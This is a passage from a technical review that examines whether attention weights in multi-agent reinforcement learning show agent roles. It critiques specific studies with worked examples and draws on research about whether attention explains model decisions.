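As $z_i$ approaches $z_j$, this ratio approaches 1 for any query. A difference of 0.1 between two agents' scores makes their weights differ by only about 11%. Training pulls together the representations of agents in the same group, so those agents will usually have similar weights too. The heatmap is therefore weak evidence that attention found the groups independently. The problem is worse in methods that build a grouping into the attention layer.

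Differences between groups are less automatic, because different keys can receive the same score. The ACORM paper interprets several of these differences. One head gave its largest weights to the Medivac and to injured units, which the paper calls an injury-rescue pattern. In most heads, the Marauders' weights were high early in the battle and fell later, as the Marines took over the attack.

Researchers have a lot of freedom in how they interpret these attention weights. In the injury-rescue reading of step 36, Marines 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 are low-health units. In a second reading of the same step, based on two other heads, Marines 2, 3 and 5 make the final attacks while the low-health Marines 4, 6 and 7 support them. Marines 3 and 5, who were injured units in the first reading, are leading attackers in the second. An injured Marine can still attack, but a high weight on Marine 3 would have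 fitted either reading.

In Qatten, an attention weight directly multiplies an agent's value $Q_i$. ACORM instead combines the attention layer's output with the global state and uses the result to generate the mixer's parameters. A high weight on a Marine means that its role representation makes up a large share of that output, but the resulting parameters could raise or lower the influence of the Marine's own value.

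To test whether the attention layer helps, the researchers removed it from ACORM and trained on three of the hardest StarCraft maps, with five runs each. Win rates fell but stayed above those of QMIX, the algorithm ACORM builds on. Also removing the network that encodes past states made little further difference, so the benefit came from the attention layer. Removing the contrastive loss also lowered win rates. These results show that both the attention layer and the contrastive loss help training, but not whether agents with similar attention weights share a role.

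### Links between actions

Gupta and colleagues wrote the rules of the games they studied, so they knew which information the agents needed. In the game described earlier, the two agents with the highest private numbers must act and the other four must wait. Each of the six agents has two possible actions, which gives a matrix of 12 rows and 12 columns. The attention layer runs while the agents choose their actions. All agents share one encoder, none has a role label, and only their private numbers distinguish them.

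Averaged over the heads, the row for an agent's "act" option spreads weight broadly across the other agents' "act" options, as expected when agents need to compare numbers. Gupta and colleagues also trained agents on a version with an extra penalty when two agents with numbers less than 0.1 apart both act. There, several heads put heavy weight on the links from one agent's "act" to other agents' "wait", and the weights were sharper overall. This difference is in the expected direction, because the penalty makes it more important to know whether a close rival will wait.

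Neither matrix can show stable roles, however, because the games have none. Each round uses new numbers, so each agent is equally likely to be one of the two that act. The network also treats all agents alike apart from these numbers. Over many rounds, the average weight between two options can therefore depend only on which actions they are and whether they belong to the same agent, so the 144 cells can hold at most eight different values.

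To get an agent-by-agent matrix, a researcher could add each teammate's two columns and average each agent's two rows. This would give every teammate the same average weight. If each agent put 0.3 of its attention on its own options, each of its five teammates would get 0.14. The averaged matrix would show uniform mixing among teammates, even though the team divides its work sharply in every round, with two agents acting and four waiting.

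Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the policy depends on these links. The full system succeeded in 95.7% of evaluation rounds, while the other methods succeeded in 23.2% to 45.0%. When they removed all links between different agents' actions, success fell to about the level of agents that decide independently, so the team needs information to pass between agents. The test does not show whether any particular head or link does what its pattern suggests. Testing that would require removing specific links, such as only those from "act" to "wait".

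### A shift from 0.502 to 0.541

In *Escaping Local Views*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) present a system called ELV and infer changing relationships between agents from much smaller differences. Each agent summarises its observations and history as a set of learned vectors called concepts. Another network combines all the agents' concepts into a shared context, $z$. ELV uses $z$ to weight each agent's concepts, then calculates the agent's action values from the weighted concepts, so the weights affect behaviour. The agents have no role labels, but their observations include their own attributes and the states of allies and enemies.

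In the example, a StarCraft battle, Agent 1 divided its "dependency" between two teammates. The scores were about 0.502 and 0.498 during a joint retreat and barely changed when the team gathered for a counter-attack. Later, when Agent 3 chased an enemy and Agent 1 supported it from a distance, Agent 1's dependency on Agent 3 rose to 0.541. Sun and colleagues conclude that ELV prioritizes the agent engaging the key target over agents that are only nearby.

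Scores of 0.541 and 0.459 still have 99.5% of the maximum entropy. If an attention layer used them as weights, its output would be close to a plain average. Even so, a shift this small could be a good sign that agents had split up if the scores stayed between 0.49 and 0.51 in hundreds of battles and reached 0.54 only during splits. It would still be weak evidence of how much the split affected Agent 1's actions.

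Sun and colleagues illustrate three phases of one battle, which is not enough to show how much the attention scores normally vary. Their interpretation also fits each result too easily. They take balanced scores to mean that a simple retreat needs balanced attention, stable scores to mean that a common target makes a shift unnecessary, and unequal scores to mean that one agent is supporting another. Predicting the scores for each kind of manoeuvre before looking at them would be a stronger test.

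There is a more basic problem with the formula for the scores. Sun and colleagues first calculate an interaction score for every pair of concepts from agents $i$ and $j$, then add up these scores to get $M_{ij}$. Each interaction score joins the two concepts end to end and applies a linear function, which can be split into one part for each concept. With $K$ concepts per agent, the total is

$$M_{ij} = K\sum_{k} u^\top W_a c_i^k + K\sum_{m} u^\top W_b c_j^m + \text{constant} = A_i + B_j + \text{constant}$$

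where $u$ depends only on the shared context, and $W_a$ and $W_b$ are the two halves of the learned matrix. A softmax over agent $i$'s teammates then gives the dependency score:

$$D_{ij} = \frac{\exp(A_i + B_j)}{\sum_{l \neq i} \exp(A_i + B_l)} = \frac{\exp(B_j)}{\sum_{l \neq i} \exp(B_l)}$$

In the formula as printed, the term for agent $i$ cancels out, so every agent ranks its teammates by the same quantity, $B_j$. Agent 1's score of 0.541 shows that Agent 3 ranked above the other teammate at that moment, but any agent choosing between those two would have ranked Agent 3 higher. The score therefore cannot show a special relationship between Agents 1 and 3.

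Such a score could never show blocks either. In a team of four with pairs 1–2 and 3–4, agent 1 would have to attend more to agent 2 than to agent 3, which requires $B_2 > B_3$, while agent 4 would have to do the reverse, which requires $B_3 > B_2$. The score can still show heavy columns. Sun and colleagues also observed that dependence on a teammate tended to fall as the teammate lost health, which fits this limit well because the change is in the attended agent.

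Sun and colleagues calculate the dependency scores only for the analysis. The weights that ELV uses to choose actions divide each agent's attention among its own concepts. Part of the formula for these weights is meant to capture interactions with teammates, but the teammates' concepts add the same amount to the score of each of the agent's own concepts, so the same cancellation occurs. Teammates can still influence the weights through the shared context. In an ablation on one StarCraft map, removing the interaction module made only a minor difference. Sun and colleagues suggest that the module matters more when the task demands tighter cooperation.

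### Distance, messages and hubs

In several other studies, the weights follow how close agents are or how often they communicate. *Asynchronous Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication* uses an attention layer in the communication channel and shows one agent's row of weights at three moments in Cooperative Navigation, where all five agents have the same kind of job. Agent 0 started with exactly equal weights, then gave more weight to agent 3, and later to agents 1 and 4, which had come within communication range. At the third moment, agent 2 also had a fairly large weight though it was not connected, which the study attributes to frequent communication earlier in the episode. Proximity and message frequency are both reasonable explanations, but together they could account for almost any single row. Measuring both across many time steps would show how well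 they predict the weights.

In *Hierarchical GNN-Based Multi-Agent Learning for Dynamic Queue-Jump Lane and Emergency Vehicle Corridor* (2026), connected vehicles visibly divide the work of clearing a path for an emergency vehicle. Those in the left lane move quickly to the right, while those in the next lane slow down to open gaps. The attention weights of the planner that coordinates them depend mainly on which vehicles are nearby and in the way. Vehicles directly ahead of the emergency vehicle in the lane to be cleared had weights of 0.3 to 0.5, and weights fell with distance. An observer could not infer the two lanes' different jobs from this pattern alone.

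The study also found that attention spread more widely in dense traffic, and interpreted this as coordination among larger groups. Some of this spread would occur even without coordination, because the same total attention is divided among more neighbours. A vehicle that attends equally to 4 neighbours gives each a weight of 0.25, and one that attends equally to 12 gives each about 0.08. Dividing the entropy of the weights by its maximum for that number of neighbours would remove this effect.

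Larger teams may develop hubs, which appear as heavy columns in the attention matrix. In *Understanding Graph Attention for Learning Multi-Agent Coordination*, Tu, Chang and Gao (2026) trained teams of 3 to 50 agents with attention in the policy. Their project page reports, without numbers, that hubs emerge as teams grow and that communication is more focused than under MAPPO, a common actor-critic method. Some of the sparsity comes from the design, which restricts links to nearby agents and caps the number of links per agent. An agent in the middle of the formation could also become a hub because more teammates are within reach. To show that hubs are roles, researchers would need to find that the same agents, or agents doing the same job, remain hubs as they move.

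### Example frames and averages

The studies with the most detailed interpretations usually show only a small sample of their weights.

| Study | Agents | Where the attention sits | What the published weights cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iqbal and Sha | 8 | Critic | One rover with several tower partners, plus each head's entropy during training |
| *Attention-Guided Contrastive Role Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* | 10 | Mixer | Selected steps of one battle |
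| Gupta and colleagues | 6 | Policy | The final trained network in each of two games |
| Sun and colleagues | 3 | Value network that chooses actions | Three phases of one battle |
| *Asynchronous Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication* | 5 | Communication channel | One agent at three moments |

The first four studies trained each method five or six times, but those repetitions support their performance scores and don't show that the same attention pattern appeared in every run. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise plots allies' positions and attention weights for a single example, and concludes that the weights reflect "meaningful inter-agent correlations". Hong averages over many situations, but uses agents that have role labels.

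One frame can show that a pattern occurs but not how often, and the risk of picking a misleading frame grows with the number available. A battle of 40 steps with four heads produces 160 rows of attention weights even if only one agent or the global state attends. If a striking but meaningless pattern appears in 2% of rows, a researcher who looks through them all will find about three examples. Choosing the steps by a rule fixed in advance removes much of the freedom to pick such examples.

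*Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026) shows how to check an average, although it does not study roles. Its agents interact on simulated social networks, one of them with 1,000 agents. The researchers averaged each agent's attention weights over 200 episodes, or 4,000 steps, and asked how far such averages were from a reference based on 10,000 samples. They measured the gap by the total variation distance:

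$$TV_i = \frac{1}{2} \sum_j \left| \bar{\alpha}_{ij} - \bar{\alpha}^*_{ij} \right|$$

Here $\bar{\alpha}_{ij}$ is the estimated average weight and $\bar{\alpha}^*_{ij}$ is the reference. The distance is the share of an agent's attention that would have to move for the two rows to match. The researchers also extracted the weights by a second method, in which all agents had taken the same previous action, and found that this did not significantly affect their results.

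On this measure, Agent 1's scores shift by about 0.04 in the ELV battle. A researcher could compare that shift with the usual distance between randomly chosen steps, and with the distance between the average scores for retreats and splits over many battles.

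## Why can the weights differ from what the network uses?

The attention layer multiplies each weight by a value vector, adds up the products and passes the sum to later layers, which usually also receive the agent's own observation. Any of these steps can make the weights an unfaithful explanation, meaning one that doesn't match what the network uses to produce its output. The formula that produces the weights can also make them unfaithful.

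### A large weight on a small value

Suppose agent 4 has died and the environment replaces its observation with zeros. If the layer has no bias terms, agent 4's key and value are both zero, so every living agent gives it a score of 0. Agent 1 gives its living teammates scores of −1 and −2, so the dead agent has the highest score in agent 1's row.

| Teammate | Score | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Weight × length | Share of total |
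|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 | 58% |
| 3 | −2 | 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 | 42% |
| 4 (dead) | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The last two columns apply a correction from Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. They measure a token's contribution by the length of the vector that actually enters the sum,

$$\| \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \|, \qquad f(x_j) = W_O v_j$$

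where $W_O$ is the matrix that each head applies to its output. In BERT, a language model from 2018, the length of $f(x_j)$ typically varied by about 22% around its average, so for most words the correction is modest. It matters much more for the marker that separates two passages of text. That marker receives very large weights in BERT, but its vectors tend to be shortest where its weights are largest (a rank correlation of −0.69), and it contributes little. In a translation system, the corrected weights also matched words to their translations more accurately than the raw weights did.

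However, a vector's length doesn't show its direction, so long vectors can cancel out. If agent 1 gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two teammates whose values are (3, 0) and (−3, 0), each contributes a vector of length 1.5, but the layer outputs zero. The correction can rule out a teammate that passes almost nothing, but a long vector isn't proof that the teammate affected the action.

### Weight that has to go somewhere

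The weight on the dead agent does leave only 0.33 for the living teammates, so their information arrives at a third of its full strength. This can be useful because softmax forces each row to sum to 1, so an agent cannot attend to nobody.

A scout may need only its own observation. If it spreads its weight over the team, it receives an average of everyone's information, which later layers must learn to ignore. If it puts its weight on a teammate whose value vector is near zero, it receives almost nothing. In language models, researchers call a token that collects weight this way an attention sink. Clark and colleagues suggested in 2019 that BERT attends to the separator token when nothing elsewhere is relevant. Kobayashi and colleagues measured short vectors for the separator, which supports this reading. Changing the separator's weights also had no effect on BERT's predictions of missing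 words.

In a team, a dead unit, an empty slot or a teammate with nothing to report could play the same part. If several agents use the same sink, the matrix has a heavy column, which an observer could mistake for a leader. The length of the value vectors in that column helps to distinguish the two. Designers can also provide a sink on purpose, by adding a dummy token with a score of 0 and a value of zero:

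$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{1 + \sum_l \exp(s_{il})}$$

The weights on teammates can then sum to less than 1, with the rest going to the dummy. Self-attention partly serves the same purpose by letting an agent put weight on itself instead of its teammates, which may be why Das and colleagues found it helpful for agents that had already reached their goals.

### Different weights, same output

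Suppose agents 2 and 3 both have the value vector (1, 0) and agent 4 has (0, 1). Agent 1 gives them weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, while agent 5 gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The total variation distance between the two sets of weights is 0.5, but the layer outputs (0.7, 0.3) for both agents because the output depends only on the total weight on agents 2 and 3. Moving 0.2 from that pair to agent 4 would change the output to (0.5, 0.5).

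This can mislead anyone who looks for roles by comparing rows, because agents 1 and 5 would seem to depend on different teammates. The problem is likely to arise among agents with the same job, because their values may be nearly equal. But if two teammates have identical input vectors, their keys are identical too, so they must receive equal weights. Their weights can differ arbitrarily only if the keys depend on something the values leave out. For example, the key might include a teammate's health while the value contains only its position.

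Exact duplicates are not necessary either. If the value is just a vehicle's position along a road, three vehicles at 10, 20 and 30 metres produce an output of 20 with weights of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45, and also with 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10. In general, the weights in a row can change by amounts $\delta_j$ without affecting the output whenever

$$\sum_j \delta_j v_j = 0, \qquad \sum_j \delta_j = 0$$

as long as no weight becomes negative. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that such changes always exist when the number of tokens exceeds the length of the value vectors by more than one. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so longer texts meet this condition. A team of ten agents with vectors of that length does not, and its weights are ambiguous only if some of its value vectors happen to be duplicates or to depend on one another as the vehicles'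 positions do.

Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of each row that has no effect, and call the remainder effective attention. In the first example, this turns both (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) into (0.35, 0.35, 0.3), so agents 1 and 5 have the same row. In BERT's middle layers, the method removes the peak of attention on the separator. However, effective attention weights can be negative, and a row may not sum to 1.

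Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, modify the method so that each row still sums to 1. They argue that this makes the weights explanatory, because in their experiments sets of raw weights that gave the same prediction had the same corrected weights, and swapping in different corrected weights changed the prediction. They also claim to prove that corrected weights are never negative, which is false. With values of 1, −1 and 0 and raw weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, their method gives 0.82, −0.15 and 0.33. The corrected rows are still useful for checking whether two agents receive the same information, but because they can contain negative weights, they are not shares of attention.

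### Paths around the attention layer

Most transformer layers add the agent's own vector to the attention output through a residual connection. Other networks concatenate the two, so the next layer computes something like $U x_i + V c_i$, where $x_i$ is the agent's own vector and $c_i$ is the attention output. In both designs, the agent's observation reaches the action without passing through the attention weights.

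If agent 1's own vector has length 4 and its attention output has length 1, only a fifth of the total comes from teammates, even if the attention matrix shows a weight of 0.95 on agent 2. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured this fraction in BERT as

$$r_i = \frac{\|\text{part from other tokens}\|}{\|\text{part from other tokens}\| + \|\text{part from token } i\|}$$

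and found that it fell sharply as they took more of the network into account.

| What the calculation includes | Average share from other tokens |
|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% |
| Weights and value vectors | 85.2% |
| Also the residual connection | 22.3% |
| Also layer normalisation, which rescales the result | 18.8% |

These percentages will not hold for teams of agents. BERT learns to fill in hidden words, but for the many words that are not hidden it mostly has to reproduce its input, which favours the residual path. The share from other tokens was higher in a very small version of BERT (37%) than in a large one (15%), so it may be higher again in the shallow networks that many teams use. Even a small share can determine which action the agent takes if its own observation leaves two actions nearly tied.

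If the network concatenates the vectors and all the entries of $V$ are near zero, the teammates have almost no effect on the next layer, even when the attention output has a large norm. Training then barely changes the attention weights, and any pattern in them could be left over from random initialization. This is one possible reason Iqbal and Sha's critic did as well with uniform weights in tasks where each agent's own observation was already enough for a good prediction.

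### Information that has already moved

In a network with several attention layers, only the first layer attends to the agents' separate observations. In later layers, agent 2's token also contains information from the teammates it attended to.

Suppose agent 3 sees an enemy. In the first layer, agent 2 gives nearly all its weight to agent 3, and the other two agents attend to themselves. In the second layer, agent 1 gives nearly all its weight to agent 2. Agent 1 can now react to the enemy that agent 3 saw, although neither matrix contains a large weight from agent 1 to agent 3. The same can happen over time in a communication channel with memory, because agent 2's next message may repeat what it just received.

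Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, offer a method called attention rollout to trace these indirect links. It averages the heads in each layer, mixes the result with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = 0.5\,A^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)} \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

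In the example, this gives agent 1 a weight of 0.5 on itself, 0.25 on agent 2 and 0.25 on agent 3, so the hidden link appears.

Abnar and Zuidema tested the method on a six-layer network that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They used a form of occlusion, replacing each word in turn with a placeholder and recording how much the prediction changed. They then ranked the words by this effect and measured the rank correlation with their ranking by attention. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated.

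| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Raw weights were informative in the first layer, where each token still stood for one word, but almost useless in the second. Rollout made up for this loss by the last layer. But on a larger pretrained model that classified the sentiment of film reviews, both raw weights and rollout correlated only weakly with a related measure of importance, at about 0.1 in every layer.

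One weakness of rollout is that it assumes attention and the residual connection contribute equally. If attention contributed only 20% in the three-agent example, agent 3's share would fall from 0.25 to 0.04. Rollout also leaves out the value vectors and everything the network does between attention layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as a description of propagation through the attention weights, not of how the network's internal vectors change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out, for image classifiers, that rollout does not depend on which output the researcher wants to explain. For an agent, rollout would give one row for the whole decision and could not separate the teammates that favoured attacking from those that favoured retreating.

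Mixing doesn't necessarily erase a token's identity. Brunner and colleagues could usually recover the original word from BERT's internal vectors, most easily in the early layers, and the word at a given position was typically still the largest single contributor to the vector there. A second-layer weight on agent 2's position may therefore still mostly reflect information from agent 2.

### One favourite for every agent

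Some teams use a graph attention network, or GAT, which computes scores without a dot product. In the original version, which Veličković and colleagues introduced in 2017, the score is

$$s_{ij} = \text{LeakyReLU}(a_1^\top W x_i + a_2^\top W x_j) = \text{LeakyReLU}(A_i + B_j)$$

LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative numbers by a small constant, often 0.2. A larger input always gives a larger output, so every agent ranks its teammates by $B_j$ alone. Suppose teammates 2, 3 and 4 have $B$ values of 2, 1 and 0. An agent with $A_i = 0$ gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while an agent with $A_i = -3$ gives them 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. The second agent's weights are much closer together, but both agents rank the teammates in the same order.

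A GAT layer can therefore produce a heavy column simply because its formula cannot express different preferences. That column shows that one agent ranks highest for the team as a whole, so the rows are not separate evidence of the agent's importance. ELV's dependency scores have a similar limit, but their rows are identical apart from the missing diagonal, while GAT's rows can differ in how evenly they spread the weight. The limit applies to each head separately, so an average over heads can still show blocks if one head is sharp for one group of agents and another head is sharp for the other group.

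Brody, Alon and Yahav described the problem in 2021 under the name static attention. Their repair, GATv2, applies LeakyReLU before the final vector $a$ instead of after it:

$$s_{ij} = a^\top \text{LeakyReLU}(W_1 x_i + W_2 x_j)$$

This small change is enough to allow blocks. Let $x = 1$ for a gunner and $x = -1$ for a medic. Suppose the layer calculates $x_i + x_j$ and $-(x_i + x_j)$, applies LeakyReLU to each and adds the results. Two agents of the same type then get a score of $2 - 0.4 = 1.6$, and two of different types get 0. In a team of two gunners and two medics, each agent gives a weight of 0.71 to its partner of the same type and 0.14 to each of the others. In one head of the original GAT, gunners and medics would both have to prefer gunners or both prefer medics. Dot-product attention doesn't have this restriction, as the matrix $B_1$ showed earlier.

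### The dispute over attention as explanation

These mechanisms can make weights misleading. Researchers, mostly those who study language, have disagreed since 2019 about how often this happens in trained networks.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They trained networks to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most of these networks used a recurrent encoder, which passes information from word to word before the attention layer processes the text.

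Jain and Wallace found only weak agreement between the ranking of words by attention and their ranking by gradient, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to small changes in each word. The average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets, where 1 is perfect agreement. With a simpler encoder that processed each word separately, the average ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.

The second expectation, that different weights would change the prediction, failed too. For one negative film review, the network attended most to the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found other weights that concentrated on "was" and left the prediction essentially unchanged. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the prediction by only 0.006.

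Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding test in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asking only whether the weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer, regardless of what earlier layers had done to those inputs. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the network chose a different class. The class stayed the same in at least 84% of test documents on every dataset, although these networks usually attended to ten sentences or fewer. In most cases, removing the top sentence still had more effect than removing a random one. They also removed inputs one at a time until the decision changed, which often took fewer removals when the inputs were ranked by gradients than when they were ranked by attention. That advantage largely disappeared in networks without an encoder that mixed words before the attention layer. They concluded that attention is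 a noisy indicator of importance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accept the correlation results but object to the test with alternative weights. For each text separately, Jain and Wallace had either shuffled the learned weights or searched for a very different set that left the prediction almost unchanged. They set these weights directly instead of computing them from the network's parameters, so no trained network had produced them. An average film review has 179 words and the output is a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that attention can provide one explanation among several.

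They also propose tests of their own, most of which would work for a team of agents:

- Train the network with uniform weights. On a task of sorting news articles, the score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, and Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On a task of detecting diabetes from hospital records it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Iqbal and Sha's uniform critic is the same test, and by this standard the weights from their treasure task explain little.
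- Train the network again from different random starting points, to see how much the weights vary without any attempt to change them. For some records in the diabetes task they varied a great deal.
- Give the learned weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.753 with the learned weights and 0.404 with uniform ones, so the learned weights contained real information about which words matter.

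Their last test trains a complete second network to copy the first one's predictions $\hat{y}$ while moving its attention weights as far away as possible. For each text, it minimises

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the new network and $b$ the original, TVD is the total variation distance, KL is a measure of how much two sets of weights differ, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. On all four datasets they tried, Wiegreffe and Pinter found networks with clearly different weights and nearly the same accuracy. The weights usually could not move as far as those that Jain and Wallace had found text by text, and most did poorly as guides for the simpler network. Still, Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that the result should give pause to anyone looking for one true, faithful account in the weights.

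The corresponding experiment for roles would train a second team to choose the same actions as the first, while penalising block-diagonal attention weights. If the second team learned to do this without the blocks, they would not be necessary for that behaviour, though the first team might still depend on them.

Both sides mainly asked how much an input matters. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) also ask whether it counts for or against the network's answer. They remove the most heavily weighted input and check whether the network becomes less confident in its original answer. Often it becomes more confident, which means the input had counted against that answer. They compared nine explanation methods, and the ones that did worst were those that cannot show whether an input counts for or against an answer, including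 raw attention.

An agent's attention weights don't show whether another agent's information makes an action more or less likely. Suppose agent 1 attacks with a probability of 0.60 and gives a weight of 0.8 to a medic. If blanking the medic's information raises that probability to 0.75, the information was making the attack less likely. An observer who read the large weight as support for the attack would get the direction of the effect wrong.

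### Newer evidence from transformers

The 2019 experiments used recurrent networks, usually with a single attention layer at the end. Later work covers transformers, which use attention throughout the network.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies a language model that sometimes uses a word it has been told not to use. In cases where the word was very likely to begin with, average attention to the forbidden word and to "Do not" in the instruction was nearly the same whether the model failed or succeeded. The share on the forbidden word was 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, and the share on "Do not" was 0.006 in both. These figures average over heads and layers, so they could miss a few heads that behave differently. The study calls attention weights a routing signal, not a direct measure of what information the model uses.

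Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review the dispute and conclude that pictures of attention are good for forming hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by changing the network. They warn that such tests can miss a component's role when another component does the same job, because removing either one alone changes little. For example, if two scouts report the same enemy, blanking either one alone would leave agent 1's action unchanged, even though agent 1 depends on hearing from at least one of them. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that some of the unchanged decisions in their experiment may have a similar cause, since several sentences can each reveal a document's topic.

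Researchers still use weights as explanations. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) agrees with Wiegreffe and Pinter. It presents highly weighted sentences as reasons for predicting which law applies to a case, and checks how predictions change without those sentences. In multi-agent learning, Poupart and colleagues list reliable evaluation of such methods as a priority, because nobody has a set of correct explanations to compare the results with.

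### What carries over to agents

The algebra applies to any layer that uses the same formula, whether its tokens are words or agents, but the correlations measured on text are less likely to hold for agents. A team has far fewer tokens than a film review, which leaves less room for alternative weights, and its actions affect what every agent observes next. Weights that leave one decision unchanged might still alter the course of a battle if they were used for 40 steps.

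The contrast between encoders may be the most useful result for interpreting attention between agents. Weights agreed better with other measures when each word reached the attention layer without being mixed with information from other words, and Abnar and Zuidema found the same in the first layer of their transformer. By analogy, agreement may be better with a single attention layer over separately encoded observations than with several attention layers or agents that have already exchanged messages for several steps. This is only an analogy until someone measures the agreement in the team itself, for example by removing links.

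### Uniform attention with different jobs

Conversely, a team can divide its labour even when its attention matrix is uniform. Suppose four agents share one network, and each observes the range of its own weapon. If the query matrix is zero, every score is 0 and every attention weight, including each agent's weight on itself, is exactly 0.25. The layer therefore gives every agent the team's average range. A residual or parallel path supplies the agent's own range. The last layer then applies one rule to every agent, under which those with above-average range stay back and shoot while the rest go to the front and shield them.

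The weapon ranges are 9, 8, 2 and 1, so the average is 5. Because these ranges don't change, agents 1 and 2 shoot and agents 3 and 4 shield them for the whole battle. These are roles by any behavioural test. But the attention entropy is at its maximum in every row at every step, so no clustering method could find the two groups in the attention matrix. The roles come from a later step, after the attention layer, where the network calculates the difference between each agent's own observation and the average.

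The layer is still necessary. In another team with ranges of 5, 4, 2 and 1, the average is 3, and the same rule again produces two shooters and two shields. If the designers replaced the attention output with the constant 5 from the first team, all four agents would go to the front.

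## Do ablations confirm what the weights suggest?

An ablation is an experiment that changes part of a system to measure the effect on the team's actions or results. Ablations of attention range from training a new team without the attention layer to cutting a few links in a trained policy, and researchers use them to answer different questions.

| Test | What the researcher changes | What a clear effect shows |
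|---|---|---|
| Training without attention | Removes the layer and trains from scratch | The layer helps the team learn or perform |
| Training with uniform weights | Fixes all weights at the same value and trains from scratch | Selective weights help the team learn or perform |
| Uniform weights in a finished policy | Replaces the learned weights after training | This policy's actions depend on unequal weights |
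| Cutting one link | Removes what agent $i$ receives from agent $j$ in the attention layer | Agent $i$ uses what arrives through that link |
| Occlusion | Blanks agent $j$'s information wherever it enters the network | Agent $i$ uses information from agent $j$, by whatever route |
| Within-group against cross-group cuts | Removes equal total weight from links inside the proposed groups and from links between them | The policy treats information from inside a group differently |

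Only the comparison in the bottom row involves groups, so none of the other tests can confirm a grouping.

### Training a new team

In *MAWAM*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained teams of two to four simulated robot arms from recorded demonstrations, with and without attention between the robots. Both versions gave each arm its own camera view and a shared one, and used the same parameter count, demonstrations and training budget. In a relay where four arms pass a shoe down a line, removing the attention between robots cut success from 95.0% to 39.0% over 100 episodes.

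The arms also had role labels, which Fan and colleagues ablated separately on two tasks.

| Task | Full system | No attention between robots | Same role label for every arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-arm relay | 95% | 39% | – |
| Passing a shoe (two arms) | 100% | 83% | – |
| Placing food (two arms) | 78% | 54% | 0% |
| Aligning a camera (three arms) | 100% | 99% | 8% |
| Lifting a barrier (two arms) | 100% | 99% | – |

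The camera task has an obvious division of labour: two arms hold a camera while the third presents a piece of meat to it. Removing attention between the arms lowered the success rate by one percentage point, but giving all three the same label lowered it by 92. With identical labels, the arms lifted the camera in 74 of 100 episodes and the meat in only 8. The arms therefore needed the labels to divide the work but hardly needed to attend to one another.

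In the relay, attention seems to help with timing. Fan and colleagues held one arm still for 16 steps after it had released the shoe. The next arm started a median of 12 steps later than usual in the full system, but only 6 steps later without attention between robots. Under this delay, the success rate was 99% with that attention and 44% without it. The result is good evidence that the arms coordinate through attention, but it cannot show that attention discovered four roles, because the labels had already supplied them.

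Training with uniform weights, as in Iqbal and Sha's uniform critic, is a narrower test because the layer still passes information between agents but weights them all equally. In *Relational Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing in High-Speed Railway Markets*, uniform weights slowed learning, but after enough training the versions with uniform and learned weights earned similar revenue. The published attention matrix comes from step 200,000 of one million, when learned weights still gave an advantage. Each version had only three training runs.

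The railway companies are also not a cooperative team in the usual sense, because each earns only its own revenue, competes with the others on overlapping routes, and cannot communicate with them. They gain from one another only when passengers combine trains from different companies. The study links the heavy weights on a company's own services to the fact that it sees its own sales but not its competitors'. That would be a reason for a company to attend to itself even if all the companies had the same role.

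A policy may depend on its learned attention weights even if a network trained with uniform attention weights performs just as well. Testing for this dependence requires changing the original policy's attention weights after training.

### Changing the weights of a finished policy

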